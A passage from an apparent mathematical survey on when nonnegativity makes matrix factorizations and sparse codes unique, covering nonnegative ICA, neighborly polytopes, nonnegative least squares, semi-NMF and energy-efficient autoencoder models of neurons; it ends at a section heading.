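Uncorrelated sources are not enough, even though whitening uses only correlations. *Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis* (Lipshutz, Pehlevan and Chklovskii, 2020) restates Plumbley's result for uncorrelated, well-grounded sources, but this version is false for three or more sources. A counterexample with three sources has codes distributed uniformly in a ball of radius 1 centred at (1,1,1). They are nonnegative and uncorrelated, and each source comes arbitrarily close to zero. Yet the ball can rotate by any angle around the diagonal without leaving the orthant. Its conical hull is exactly the round cone C, which was also the borderline case for the SSC.

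Uncorrelated sources suffice if the codes satisfy the SSC. If Qh is nonnegative for every code h, then, as in the earlier uniqueness proofs, the entries of each row of Q sum to at least the row's length, which is 1. The r row sums are the entries of Q times the all-ones vector. Q preserves length, so the squares of these sums add up to r. Since each sum is at least 1, they must all equal 1. By the second part of the SSC, each row is a coordinate vector, so Q is a permutation. Independence is therefore a convenient way, but not the only way, to guarantee wide spread.

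### Finding the rotation

*Algorithms for nonnegative independent component analysis* (Plumbley, 2003) turns the theorem into an optimisation problem. For a candidate rotation Q, the method sets the negative entries of y = Qz to zero, rotates the result back, and measures its squared distance from z. Because rotations preserve length, this squared distance is the sum of the squares of the negative entries of y. Its average over the data is zero when every entry of y is nonnegative for every data point.

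Plumbley's *Non-Negative and Geodesic approaches to Independent Component Analysis* (2002) reduces this penalty by turning two axes at a time. For each pair of outputs, the algorithm sums the products of the two outputs over the data points where they have opposite signs, giving each product a sign that depends on which output is negative. Plumbley compares this sum to a torque on the axes. The algorithm turns the pair of axes with the largest torque to the angle with the smallest penalty, and repeats until every torque is close to zero.

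Because the smallest possible penalty is zero, the algorithm can use a shortcut. It changes the angle by −2J/J′, where J is the penalty and J′ is its rate of change with the angle. This step would remove the whole error if J were quadratic in the error. For the two uniform sources, J grows roughly as the cube of the error, so each step removes about two thirds of it. An error of 9 degrees falls to about 3 degrees after one step and about 1 degree after two.

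Nonnegative principal component analysis instead updates the matrix gradually. If y₊ is the output with its negative entries set to zero, as a ReLU would do, each update adds a small multiple of

y₊(z − Qᵀy₊)ᵀ

to Q. The updates don't force Q to be orthogonal, but tend to bring it close. *A "nonnegative PCA" algorithm for independent component analysis* (2004) conjectures that this finds the sources from reasonable starting points, and gives a partial analysis. For a related gradient method that keeps the matrix orthogonal throughout, Oja and Plumbley (2004), in *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search*, proved global convergence.

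In Plumbley's test on mixed images, nonnegative principal component analysis ran for 200 passes through the data, whereas turning pairs of axes took 22.

### Tests on artificial and real mixtures

Pehlevan and colleagues tested a neural network whose first layer whitens the data and whose second layer produces nonnegative outputs. They generated 100,000 codes with 3, 5, 7 or 10 sources. Each source was zero half the time and otherwise drawn from a uniform distribution. The network had smaller errors than nonnegative principal component analysis and an online version of FastICA, a popular ordinary ICA algorithm, even though both of those algorithms received data that was already whitened.

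These codes are unusually favourable. With ten sources, each source is active alone in 1 of every 1,024 data points, so the largest data set contains about 98 pure examples of each atom. Methods that rely on separability could therefore have found the atoms too, and the experiment doesn't show how well nonnegative ICA works when pure examples are absent.

The same researchers also mixed four photographs, treating each as a source and each of its 3,969 pixels as a sample. The network again did much better than the other two methods. They had shifted the brightness of each photograph so that its darkest pixel was zero, which helps make the sources well-grounded.

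Fiori (2005), in *Quasi-Geodesic Neural Learning Algorithms Over the Orthogonal Group*, separated nine images fairly faithfully although they were not quite uncorrelated. The strongest correlation between any two, calculated from the covariances in the paper, had a magnitude of about 0.14. Noise caused more trouble than these correlations. For two mixed images, the rotation with the smallest penalty was close to the correct one when the signal's variance was about 15 times the noise's. At 2.6 times, it was far from correct, and the outputs did not resemble the original images. Strong noise distorts the whitening step and can also push correct outputs below zero.

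### What nonnegativity adds to ordinary ICA

Ordinary ICA often whitens the data first too, but it can't use signs to choose the rotation, so it chooses the one that makes the outputs as independent as possible. It does this using quantities such as kurtosis, which depends on fourth powers of the data, or estimates of mutual information.

Independence does not identify the atoms if the sources are Gaussian. Rotating whitened Gaussian data leaves their distribution unchanged, so every rotation gives independent outputs. According to *Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013), when there are as many sources as measurements, the atoms are identifiable up to order and scale if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces this to the fact that two linear combinations of independent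 variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian.

A nonnegative source can't be Gaussian, because every Gaussian variable is sometimes negative. So whenever Plumbley's theorem applies, ordinary ICA could identify the atoms from independence alone. It could also identify them when the sources are uniform on [½, 1½], where a range of rotations pass the nonnegativity test.

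Nonnegativity allows a simpler test that needs only covariances and the signs of the outputs. Nonnegativity also determines the sign of each atom, which ordinary ICA leaves open. However, the user must know where zero is, and the sources must come close to zero in the data.

### Parts that exclude each other

Donoho and Stodden acknowledged that Plumbley had in some sense already justified NMF for data with independent sources, but they considered this a result about ICA. In their images of movable parts, a limb can't be in two positions at once, so the codes for its positions are not independent. In Swimmer, any two of these codes have a correlation of −⅓. The four codes for each limb sum to one, so the covariance matrix of all 16 codes has rank 12, and whitening can't produce 16 uncorrelated outputs.

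Even when whitening is possible, correlated sources cause errors. After whitening, the cosine of the angle between two atoms is minus the correlation between their sources. If the correlation is −½, the atoms are 60 degrees apart, so the wedge between them can rotate through 30 degrees and stay inside the quarter-plane. If the correlation is positive, the atoms are more than 90 degrees apart, so no rotation makes every output nonnegative when the codes come close to both axes. Whitened outputs are uncorrelated, so they cannot equal the true sources in either case.

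Other methods don't always need independence if the sources take a wide enough range of joint values. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) study networks that encode sources with nonnegative units while using as little energy as possible. They prove that each unit responds to at most one source if the data include every combination of the sources' extreme values, however often each combination occurs. Two positions of the same limb still fail this condition, because they never appear together.

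## With a known dictionary, does nonnegativity make the code unique?

When the atoms are linearly independent, as ICA and most of the earlier methods require, a known dictionary determines the codes. An overcomplete dictionary D, with N atoms in m < N dimensions, may not determine them. A data point x gives m equations, x = Dz, for the N entries of its code z. If these equations have a solution, they have infinitely many, but sometimes only one is nonnegative.

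### Four atoms on a curve

Suppose the atoms are (1, t, t²) for t = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are (1,1,1), (1,2,4), (1,3,9) and (1,4,16). The second atom, x, has the code (0,1,0,0), but it also equals ⅓ times the first atom, plus the third, minus ⅓ times the fourth.

No other code for x is nonnegative. To see this, let h = (4,−4,1). The inner product of h with the atom for t is 4 − 4t + t² = (t−2)², which is 0 for the second atom and 1, 1 and 4 for the others. Taking the inner product of h with both sides of x = Dz therefore gives

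0 = z₁ + z₃ + 4z₄.

Nonnegative terms can't cancel, so z₁, z₃ and z₄ are all zero. This argument never assumes that z is sparse.

Some mixtures of two atoms have more than one nonnegative code. The point (4,10,28) is the first atom plus three times the third, but it is also three times the second plus the fourth. A mixture of the first two atoms has only one nonnegative code, because the inner product of h = (2,−3,1) with an atom is (t−1)(t−2), which is zero for those two atoms and positive for the others. Every atom's first coordinate is 1, so we can plot just the other two, which makes the atoms the corners of a quadrilateral. If we divide each mixture by its first coordinate, mixtures of the first two atoms lie on a side, and (4,10,28) lies where the diagonals cross.

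### Testing the kernel

Two codes for the same data point differ by a vector v with Dv = 0. These vectors form the kernel of D, which in the example consists of the multiples of (1,−3,3,−1). Adding a small positive multiple of v to a nonnegative code z gives another nonnegative code unless v has a negative entry where z is zero. Foucart and Koslicki (2014), in *Sparse Recovery by means of Nonnegative Least Squares*, state that z is the only nonnegative code for its data point exactly when every nonzero kernel vector has a negative entry outside the support of z. They point out that convex optimisation can check this condition for a code that an algorithm has returned.

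A code is k-sparse if it has at most k nonzero entries. Every k-sparse nonnegative code is unique exactly when every nonzero kernel vector has at least k + 1 negative entries. If some kernel vector v had only k negative entries, a code that is positive at those k positions and zero elsewhere would not be unique. Since −v is also in the kernel, v needs at least k + 1 positive entries too. In the example, each nonzero kernel vector has two positive and two negative entries, so every 1-sparse nonnegative code is unique, but some 2-sparse ones are not.

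This also gives the smallest number of measurements (coordinates of x) that could be enough. Any m + 1 atoms in m dimensions are linearly dependent, so some nonzero kernel vector has at most m + 1 nonzero entries. Uniqueness requires that vector to have at least 2k + 2 nonzero entries, so m ≥ 2k + 1. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010) proved this bound geometrically in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*.

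### Atoms that surround the origin

If the kernel contains a nonzero vector z₀ with no negative entries, then no nonnegative code is unique, however sparse it is. Adding any positive multiple of z₀ to the code gives another nonnegative code for the same data point. A single pair of atoms with equal length and opposite directions is enough to produce such a z₀, because equal amounts of the two cancel.

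If every entry of z₀ is strictly positive, adding a large enough multiple of z₀ makes any signed code nonnegative, so nonnegative codes can produce every data point that signed codes can. Slawski and Hein (2012) observe in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* that nonnegativity then doesn't restrict the data, and that if the atoms span the whole space, a nonnegative fit can reproduce any vector exactly, including pure noise.

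A further criterion, such as sparsity, is then needed to choose the code. Suppose the atoms are (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,−1)/√2, and x = (1,1) came from the code (1,1,0). The nonnegative codes for x are (1+s, 1+s, √2s) for every s ≥ 0. Both the fewest nonzero entries and the smallest sum occur at s = 0, which gives the original code. If negative entries were allowed, (0,0,−√2) would be the best code by both criteria, with one nonzero entry instead of two and a sum of absolute values of 1.41 instead of 2. Recovering the original code in this example therefore requires both nonnegativity and sparsity.

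In general, minimising the sum recovers a nonnegative code z exactly when every nonzero kernel vector with no negative entry outside the support of z has a positive sum. Foucart and Koslicki note that this condition holds whenever minimising the sum of absolute values over all signed codes would recover z. Adding a nonnegativity constraint to that minimisation can therefore help recovery but cannot prevent it.

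Wang and colleagues prove that a nonnegative z₀ exists unless all the atoms lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin. If the convex hull of the atoms contains the origin, the weights that produce the origin form such a z₀. Otherwise, a plane separates the hull from the origin, so some vector h has a positive inner product with every atom. These inner products are the entries of hᵀD, so hᵀD is a strictly positive vector in the row space of D, the set of all linear combinations of its rows. Uniqueness is therefore possible only if the row space contains a strictly positive vector.

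This always holds in ordinary NMF, because the all-ones vector has a positive inner product with every nonzero, nonnegative atom, but it can fail in semi-NMF.

### Neighborly polytopes

If such an h exists, we can divide x and each atom by its own inner product with h, as earlier methods divided by column sums. The rescaled vectors all lie on the flat slice where hᵀy = 1, and a nonnegative code writes the rescaled x as a weighted average of the rescaled atoms. The convex hull of these atoms is a polytope, like the quadrilateral above.

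For atoms in general position, a code with k nonzero entries is the only nonnegative one exactly when its k atoms generate a face of the cone spanned by all the atoms (Donoho and Tanner, 2008, *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications*). On the slice, this means those atoms are the corners of a face of the polytope.

A polytope is k-neighborly if every k of its corners are the corners of a face. The quadrilateral is 1-neighborly but not 2-neighborly, because its diagonals are not sides. In three dimensions, only a tetrahedron has an edge between every two corners. In four or more dimensions, polytopes with any number of corners can have this property. Donoho and Tanner connected neighborliness with sparse nonnegative solutions in 2005. Every k-sparse nonnegative code is unique exactly when the polytope of rescaled atoms has all N atoms as corners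 and is k-neighborly.

Wang and colleagues state this equivalence without the rescaling, but it fails without it. The atoms (1,0), (0,1) and (2,2) are the corners of a triangle, so the polytope is as neighborly as possible. But (2,2) has two nonnegative codes, because it is both the third atom and twice the first plus twice the second. Dividing each atom by the sum of its entries turns the third into the midpoint of the other two, so it is no longer a corner.

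The curve from the example shows that 2k + 1 measurements can be enough. Let the atoms be (1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ) for any N different values of t, and consider a code that uses the atoms for t₁, …, tₖ. The polynomial

(t − t₁)²(t − t₂)² ⋯ (t − tₖ)²

is zero at those k values and positive everywhere else. It has degree 2k, so its coefficients form a vector h with 2k + 1 entries, and the argument used for t = 2 shows that the code is unique. With 201 measurements, every nonnegative code with up to 100 nonzero entries is unique, even if the dictionary has a million atoms. Donoho and Tanner obtain the same count from a dictionary built from a constant and the lowest-frequency sines and cosines.

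These guarantees require exact data. For k = 1 and values of t spaced 0.01 apart, replacing an atom with the average of its two neighbours changes only the last coordinate of x, by 0.0001. An error of that size in x could therefore change the code completely.

### A guarantee from inner products

Checking whether a large polytope is neighborly is difficult, but inner products between atoms give a simple sufficient condition. Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky proved it in 2008. Let u₁, …, u_N be the atoms after rescaling so that hᵀuᵢ = 1, and let σ be the largest value of |uᵢᵀuⱼ|/‖uᵢ‖² over all pairs of different atoms. Ramamurthy, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2013), in *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations*, call σ the one-sided coherence. The theorem says that a nonnegative code with k nonzero entries is the only nonnegative one if

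k < ½(1 + 1/σ).

The kernel test gives a short proof.

1. Let v be a nonzero kernel vector of the rescaled dictionary, and let T be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Taking the inner product of uᵢ with v₁u₁ + … + v_Nu_N = 0 shows that |vᵢ| ≤ σ(T − |vᵢ|), so no entry is larger in size than σT/(1+σ).
2. Taking the inner product with h instead shows that the entries of v sum to zero. The absolute values of the negative entries therefore add up to T/2.
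3. There must be at least (T/2) ÷ (σT/(1+σ)) = ½(1 + 1/σ) negative entries. That is more than k, so at least one lies outside the support of the code. Rescaling the atoms by positive numbers doesn't change the signs in the kernel, so the conclusion holds for D too.

The strictly positive vector hᵀD is what makes the second step possible. Without it, a kernel vector might have no negative entries at all.

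In the example with four atoms, σ = 7, because the inner product of (1,1,1) and (1,4,16) is 21 and the squared length of (1,1,1) is 3. The condition is then k < 0.57, which covers no nonzero code. But we can replace the equations x = Dz with any equivalent set, which changes the inner products but not the codes. Elad, Zibulevsky and Bruckstein (2008) describe this conditioning step in *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique*. Making the rows of D orthonormal reduces σ to 9/11, so the condition becomes k < 1.11 and covers every code with one nonzero entry, the most that is possible here.

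Ramamurthy and colleagues propose replacing σ with the largest absolute cosine between two atoms, which rescaling doesn't affect, but the resulting bound is false. For three unit vectors in the plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the largest absolute cosine is ½, so the bound would make every code with one nonzero entry unique. But the middle vector is the sum of the other two, so it also has a code with two nonzero entries.

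Inner products can also give a limit far below the true one. Wang and colleagues report that the 2008 theorem guarantees uniqueness only for k up to order √N. They study dictionaries whose entries are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, plus one row of ones. If m is a fixed fraction of N, however small, then with high probability every code with at most some fixed fraction of N nonzero entries is unique. Matrices of zeros and ones arise when engineers infer the state of individual network links from measurements along whole routes.

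### Least squares without a penalty

Nonnegative least squares finds the z ≥ 0 that minimises ‖x − Dz‖. If x has only one nonnegative code, that code has zero error and every other nonnegative vector has a positive error. The method therefore recovers a sparse code without a sparsity penalty. Donoho and Tanner point out that maximising entropy or minimising the sum of squares, subject to x = Dz and z ≥ 0, would return the same code, because no other code satisfies the constraints.

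For some dictionaries, the usual sparsity penalty can't distinguish between exact nonnegative codes. Foucart and Koslicki consider nonnegative atoms whose entries sum to one. Adding up the coordinates of x = Dz shows that every code has the same sum as x, so minimising the sum doesn't rule out any nonnegative code. If the minimisation has a unique solution, that solution must therefore be the only nonnegative code. In their application, each atom records how often each short DNA word occurs in one organism, and the code gives the amount of each organism in a sample. On a chosen set of organisms, nonnegative least squares recovered all nonnegative codes, while minimising the sum of absolute values could fail for signed codes on the same set.

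Lawson and Hanson's standard algorithm, from 1974, also builds the code one atom at a time. It starts with no atoms, adds the one with the largest positive inner product with the remaining error, and refits all the weights by least squares. If a weight becomes negative, the algorithm removes atoms until no weight is negative. Apart from this removal step, it closely resembles orthogonal matching pursuit, a popular sparse coding method.

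With noisy data, one might expect a method without a penalty to fit the noise. Slawski and Hein show that the position of the atoms can prevent this. Give the atoms unit length, and suppose that some unit vector w has an inner product of at least τ > 0 with each of them. Nonnegative weights can't cancel in the direction of w, so

‖Dz‖ ≥ wᵀDz ≥ τ(z₁ + … + z_N).

The least-squares fit Dz is never longer than x, so the weights sum to at most ‖x‖/τ. This bound works like the lasso, which limits the sum of absolute weights to make codes sparse. The largest possible τ is the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the atoms. For example, if all the cosines between atoms are at least ¼, that distance is at least ½.

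When τ stays above a fixed constant, Slawski and Hein prove an error bound of the same order as a standard bound for the lasso. The error can go to zero even if the number of atoms grows almost exponentially with the number of measurements. Unlike the lasso, nonnegative least squares has no penalty strength to choose. *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements* (Kueng and Jung, 2016) also proves guarantees for this method when the noise strength is unknown.

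However, it isn't enough for the atoms to lie on one side of a plane. N orthonormal atoms meet this condition, but their largest τ is only 1/√N. With these atoms, if the data are pure noise, nonnegative least squares sets the negative coefficients to zero and keeps the positive ones, so on average it fits half of the noise energy in their span.

### Random atoms

How likely are N atoms to lie on one side of a plane if nothing arranges them that way? Wendel answered this in 1962 for independent atoms from a distribution symmetric about the origin, in general position. The probability is

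P(m, N) = 2^(−(N−1)) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, m−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. This is also the chance of at most m − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For three random directions in the plane, it is ¾.

The proof uses symmetry. Reversing each atom at random doesn't change the distribution, so we can fix N lines through the origin and choose a direction along each by tossing a coin. The N planes perpendicular to these lines divide space into regions. Each region corresponds to the one choice of directions that gives every atom a positive inner product with every vector h in the region. The probability is therefore the number of regions divided by 2ᴺ. Each new plane adds as many regions as the earlier planes cut it into, so the total is twice the bracketed sum.

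At N = 2m the probability is exactly ½, because at most m − 1 heads in 2m − 1 tosses is as likely as at most m − 1 tails. Beyond that point the expected number of heads, (N−1)/2, exceeds m − 1, while the typical variation is only about √N/2. The probability then collapses, as these values for m = 100 show:

| Number of atoms N | Probability that all lie on one side |
|---|---|
| 180 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.50 |
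| 220 | 0.09 |
| 250 | Less than 0.001 |
| 300 | About 3 in a billion |

The sparse autoencoder described earlier has four times as many atoms as dimensions. A random dictionary with that ratio would almost never satisfy the condition, but a trained dictionary isn't necessarily random.

Donoho and Tanner extend the formula to individual codes. A code with k nonzero entries is unique if some vector h is perpendicular to the k atoms the code uses and has a positive inner product with all the others. Projecting out the k atoms leaves the other N − k in m − k dimensions, so the probability is P(m − k, N − k). It equals ½ when k = 2m − N. With 150 atoms in 100 dimensions, the probability is 0.97 for a code with 30 nonzero entries, 0.50 for one with 50, and 0.01 for one with 70. Once N is well above 2m, even codes with a single nonzero entry are almost never unique.

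Adding a coordinate equal to 1 to every atom can change this. The atoms then always lie on one side of a plane, and the new coordinate of x equals the sum of the code's entries. Donoho and Tanner prove that for Gaussian atoms with this extra coordinate, most sufficiently sparse codes become unique even when N is much larger than 2m. They plot m/N against k/m, each from 0 to 1. In the limit of large dictionaries, typical codes are unique over 31 percent of this square without the extra coordinate and over 56 percent with it.

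## What is identified when only the codes are nonnegative?

If the dictionary is known, each data point can have a unique nonnegative code. If the dictionary must also be learned and its atoms may have negative entries, the problem is called semi-NMF. *Convex and semi-nonnegative matrix factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2010) introduced semi-NMF to extend NMF to data with negative entries. Each atom can be read as the centre of a cluster, and each code as how strongly a data point belongs to each cluster, so the paper's algorithm starts from the output of k-means, a standard clustering method.

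### Mixing the codes

Let B be any invertible matrix with no negative entries. Then X = (WB⁻¹)(BH), where BH is nonnegative because both of its factors are, and WB⁻¹ is an allowed dictionary because dictionary entries can have either sign.

For example, take B = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]]. The first row of codes becomes h₁ + 0.5h₂ and the second stays the same, while the atoms become w₁ and w₂ − 0.5w₁. Any positive number t can replace 0.5, and as t grows, the second atom turns towards −w₁. Ordinary NMF limits t because the atom's entries must stay nonnegative, but here t can grow without limit. So with two or more independent atoms, nonnegative codes alone never identify the dictionary. If r equals the rank of X, they determine only the subspace that the atoms span, which can be found from X without the nonnegativity constraint.

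This B also makes the codes denser. A data point that used only w₂ had the code (0, 1) and now has the code (0.5, 1). If the data use each atom half the time, independently, the share of zeros falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. No invertible nonnegative B can increase the number of zeros. Each new row of codes is a sum of old rows with nonnegative weights, and because B is invertible, we can pair each new row with a different old row that has a positive weight in it. Nothing cancels, so the new row is nonzero wherever its paired old row is. Counting zeros therefore never favours these rivals over the true codes, though it can still favour rivals from a B with negative entries.

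### One extra atom at most

Requiring nonnegative codes also does little to restrict which data a dictionary can fit. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) proves that X always has an exact semi-NMF with at most rank(X) + 1 atoms. Given any exact factorization with signed codes and atoms a₁, …, aₖ, adding the atom −(a₁ + … + aₖ) makes the k + 1 atoms sum to zero. Adding the same large enough number to every entry of a code then removes its negative entries without changing the data point.

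For instance, with the atoms (1,0) and (0,1), the point (−2,3) has the code (−2,3). If we include the atom (−1,−1) as well, the point can be coded as (−2,3,0), and adding 2 to each entry gives (0,5,2).

The extra atom is unnecessary exactly when all the nonzero data points lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. A linear program can check this, so finding an exact semi-NMF with as few atoms as possible takes polynomial time, whereas the same problem for NMF is NP-hard. But Gillis and Kumar show that finding the best semi-NMF approximation of noisy data is NP-hard even with one atom, and that sometimes no best solution exists.

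Choosing one dictionary from so many requires another criterion. The volume minimisation described earlier works even when atoms have negative entries, provided the codes are sufficiently scattered. Other methods use known limits on the codes or the energy needed to produce them.

### Codes in a known polytope

Tatli and Erdogan (2022), in *Polytopic Matrix Factorization*, assume that every code lies in a polytope that the user knows in advance. Among such factorizations, they choose one with the largest det(HHᵀ). For nonnegative codes, the simplest polytope is the box in which every entry is between 0 and 1. The matrix B above turns the code (1,1) into (1.5,1), which is outside the box. Dividing the first row by 1.5 brings the code back inside but reduces det(HHᵀ) to 4/9 of its original value.

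Their identifiability condition resembles the SSC, but uses the largest ellipsoid inside the polytope instead of the round cone. For the box, this ellipsoid is the ball of radius ½ around the centre. The convex hull of the codes must contain the ball and may touch its surface only where the box does.

The proof also follows the earlier pattern. Let AH be the codes of a rival factorization, and let a be a row of A. Then aᵀh must lie between 0 and 1 for every true code h, and hence for every point in the ball. Since aᵀh varies by ‖a‖ across the ball, ‖a‖ is at most 1. Hadamard's inequality then gives |det A| ≤ 1, and the restriction on where the hull touches the ball ensures that equality holds only if A is a permutation.

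With two atoms, the codes (1, 0.75) and (0.75, 1) and their mirror images across the centre lines of the square are enough to make the factorization unique, although none is at a corner. Earlier results for the box required a code at every corner, which means 1,024 codes for ten atoms. Even without codes at the corners, each atom must still be absent from some data points and at full strength in others.

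Many other polytopes work too, including ones that require only some entries to be nonnegative or limit the sum of a group of entries. The only linear maps that carry the polytope onto itself must be those that reorder coordinates or change their signs. A regular hexagon centred on the origin fails, because rotating the codes by 60 degrees gives another equally good set. Vu Thanh also bounds the dictionary, so that atoms learned from film ratings, for example, stay between one and five stars like the ratings.

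### The code that uses the least energy

*Convex Efficient Coding* replaces the known polytope with a cost. It studies an autoencoder that neuroscientists use as a model of brain activity. The data are x = Ws, where the entries of s, the sources, may have either sign. An encoder computes hidden units z = Vx + b, and a decoder must rebuild the data exactly as x = Uz + c. No hidden unit may ever be negative. Among all networks that satisfy these constraints, the optimal one minimises

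(average of ‖z‖²) + λ(‖V‖² + ‖U‖²),

where ‖V‖² is the sum of the squared entries of V. In the brain, the first term would represent the energy cost of firing and the second the cost of synapses. The number λ > 0 sets their relative importance.

We would like each hidden unit to depend on a single source. The best network of this kind has units dⱼ(sⱼ − min sⱼ), which are zero when the source is at its minimum. To see when mixing sources would be cheaper, subtract the mean from each source and add one more unit to this network, with tiny weights w on the sources. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the sources and G = WᵀW the matrix of inner products between atoms. The new unit changes the cost in four ways:

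- Its variation adds wᵀΣw to the average activity.
- The offset that keeps it nonnegative adds (min wᵀs)², where the minimum is over the data.
- Its input weights add λwᵀG⁻¹w.
- The decoder can use smaller weights, which saves λwᵀKGKw.

Here K is a diagonal matrix with entries

Kⱼⱼ = 1/dⱼ² = √( (Σⱼⱼ + mⱼ² + λ(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ) / (λGⱼⱼ) ),

and mⱼ is the distance from the mean of source j down to its minimum. (If a source falls further below its mean than it rises above it, reverse its sign first.) Adding up the four changes gives

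(min wᵀs)² − wᵀFw, where F = λKGK − λG⁻¹ − Σ.

If this is negative for some w, mixing lowers the cost. The theorem states that the optimal autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if (min wᵀs)² ≥ wᵀFw for every w, with equality only when w lies along an axis. When all the eigenvalues of F are positive, the inequality means that the convex hull of the sources contains the ellipse yᵀF⁻¹y = 1. The paper calls such sources tightly scattered. To its authors' knowledge, no earlier identifiability condition for a form of semi-NMF was both necessary and sufficient.

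The argument with a tiny unit shows only that no small change helps. To rule out large changes, the proof expresses the problem in terms of the inner products between the codes of different data points. Swapping two units doesn't change these inner products, and the problem is convex in them, so any local minimum is global. This doesn't provide a fast algorithm, because even checking whether a matrix of inner products can come from nonnegative codes is NP-hard.

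Recovery leaves more ambiguity than the order and scale of the sources. Each unit measures its source from that source's minimum, so the original zero point is lost. Signs can also flip; for example, if a source is on in 90 percent of the data and off in the rest, its unit is active when the source is off.

### Rectangular enough

The condition is simplest when the atoms are perpendicular and have length one. F then has mⱼ² on its diagonal and minus the covariances elsewhere, and λ drops out. Dorrell and colleagues had already proved this case.

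If two uncorrelated sources each range from −1 to 1, the ellipse is the circle inscribed in the square of their possible values. The sources are "rectangular enough" if their convex hull contains this circle, so only a limited part of each corner can be missing. If the data include the corner (−1,−1), a unit that computes s₁ + s₂ needs an offset of 2 to stay nonnegative, and the square of that offset is 4. Two separate units need offsets of 1 each, and their squares add up to 2, so separate units use less energy. If s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1.3, the mixed unit needs an offset of only 1.3, whose square is 1.69, so mixing uses less energy. The two options use equal energy when the minimum of s₁ + s₂ is −√2, or about −1.41.

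Correlations between the sources don't matter if every corner is present. In that case, a mixed unit's offset is the sum of the offsets that two separate units would need, so its activity is the sum of their activities. The average square of a sum of nonnegative numbers is at least the sum of their average squares, so mixing can't reduce the energy. This is why Dorrell and colleagues emphasise range instead of independence.

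They also write, incorrectly, that the sources must mix if F has both positive and negative eigenvalues. Suppose two on/off sources are each on in 11 percent of the data, and both are on in 10 percent. F has entries of about 0.012 on the diagonal and −0.088 off it, so one eigenvalue is negative and there is no ellipse. All four corners are still present, so the sources separate. The inequality gives the right answer here.

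In simulations, Dorrell and colleagues could switch the optimal linear network from separate to mixed units by removing a single data point. This sensitivity depends on requiring exact reconstruction. When small errors are allowed, very rare points don't affect the solution. They found a similar pattern in nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. Removing corner combinations of region and position mixed the hidden units much more than correlating the two while keeping every combination.

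The same idea may explain why two experiments on brain cells that encode an animal's position gave conflicting results. Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed during each day, and the cells came to encode both position and reward. Butler and colleagues alternated specific reward locations with randomly placed rewards, and the cells kept a purely spatial code. Position and reward were correlated in both experiments, but only Butler's allowed every combination of the two. In simulated networks, the codes for position and reward stayed separate until every room had fixed rewards.

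### Similar atoms

When atoms are not perpendicular, the size of the weights also matters, and filling every corner is no longer enough. A shared unit can supply the direction that two similar atoms have in common, which lets the decoder use smaller weights.

For two atoms of length one, the theorem gives a rule in the limit of small λ. Suppose the sources have the same variance and minimum, every corner is present, and the cosine between the atoms is not negative. Then the optimal autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if the cosine between the atoms is smaller than the cosine between their rows of codes after subtracting each row's minimum. For independent sources that are uniform on [−1,1], this second cosine is ¾, so atoms less than about 41 degrees apart produce mixed units even with unlimited data.

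Sparse sources make the rule much stricter. If two independent on/off sources are each on in 5 percent of the data, the cosine between their rows is 0.05, so the atoms must be at least 87 degrees apart. Atoms 60 degrees apart would be recovered only if each source were on in more than half the cases where the other was on. Low-energy solutions therefore tend to merge similar atoms unless their sources are often on together.

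Correlation and similarity can also offset each other. *Convex Efficient Coding* reports simulations in which a network separated sources when the atoms were perpendicular, but mixed them when only the angle between atoms changed. With a different set of sources, a suitable angle made the network separate sources it had mixed.

### What this implies for single neurons

Neuroscientists often infer a neuron's function from its tuning curve, which describes how the neuron responds to different stimuli. One objection is that rotating a population's activity mixes the neurons' tuning curves but preserves all inner products between the population's responses. A linear readout rotated to match gives the same output. If the rotated population is equally good, the individual tuning curves seem arbitrary.

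Real neurons can't fire at negative rates, and this may exclude the rotations. A second theorem in *Convex Efficient Coding* gives a sufficient condition. Let μ be the vector of the neurons' average activities. Suppose there is a symmetric matrix F, with positive eigenvalues and diagonal entries μⱼ², such that the convex hull of the responses contains the ellipse centred on μ with shape F and touches it only in the axis directions. Then no rotation or reflection except a permutation keeps all the activity nonnegative.

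The proof resembles the earlier one for uncorrelated sources that satisfy the SSC. For each row o of the rotation matrix, oᵀz can't be negative anywhere on the ellipse, so (oᵀμ)² ≥ oᵀFo. Both sides sum to ‖μ‖² over all the rows, so every inequality is an equality. The restriction on touching then forces each row to lie along an axis.

The ellipse touches every facet of the orthant, so each neuron must be inactive for some stimulus. With two neurons, if each is sometimes active while the other is inactive, any rotation makes one neuron's activity negative for some stimulus.

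The paper conjectures that its condition may also be necessary, but it isn't. In one counterexample, two neurons have the responses (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), once each. Only a permutation keeps these responses nonnegative. Yet the average activity of each neuron is ⅔, so every ellipse of the required kind extends to 4/3 in each coordinate, beyond the convex hull of the responses, and the condition fails.

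The paper applies the condition to grid cells, which fire at positions arranged in a regular lattice. These cells form modules, each with its own lattice spacing. Pairs of model cells from different modules met the condition unless one module's spatial frequency was close to a whole multiple of the other's. This could explain why the brain uses separate cells for each module.

If the best set of inner products is unique and the condition holds, all optimal populations of the same size contain the same tuning curves in some order. This supports studying single neurons, but only if the brain minimises something like the assumed objective.

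### Fewer sources than dimensions

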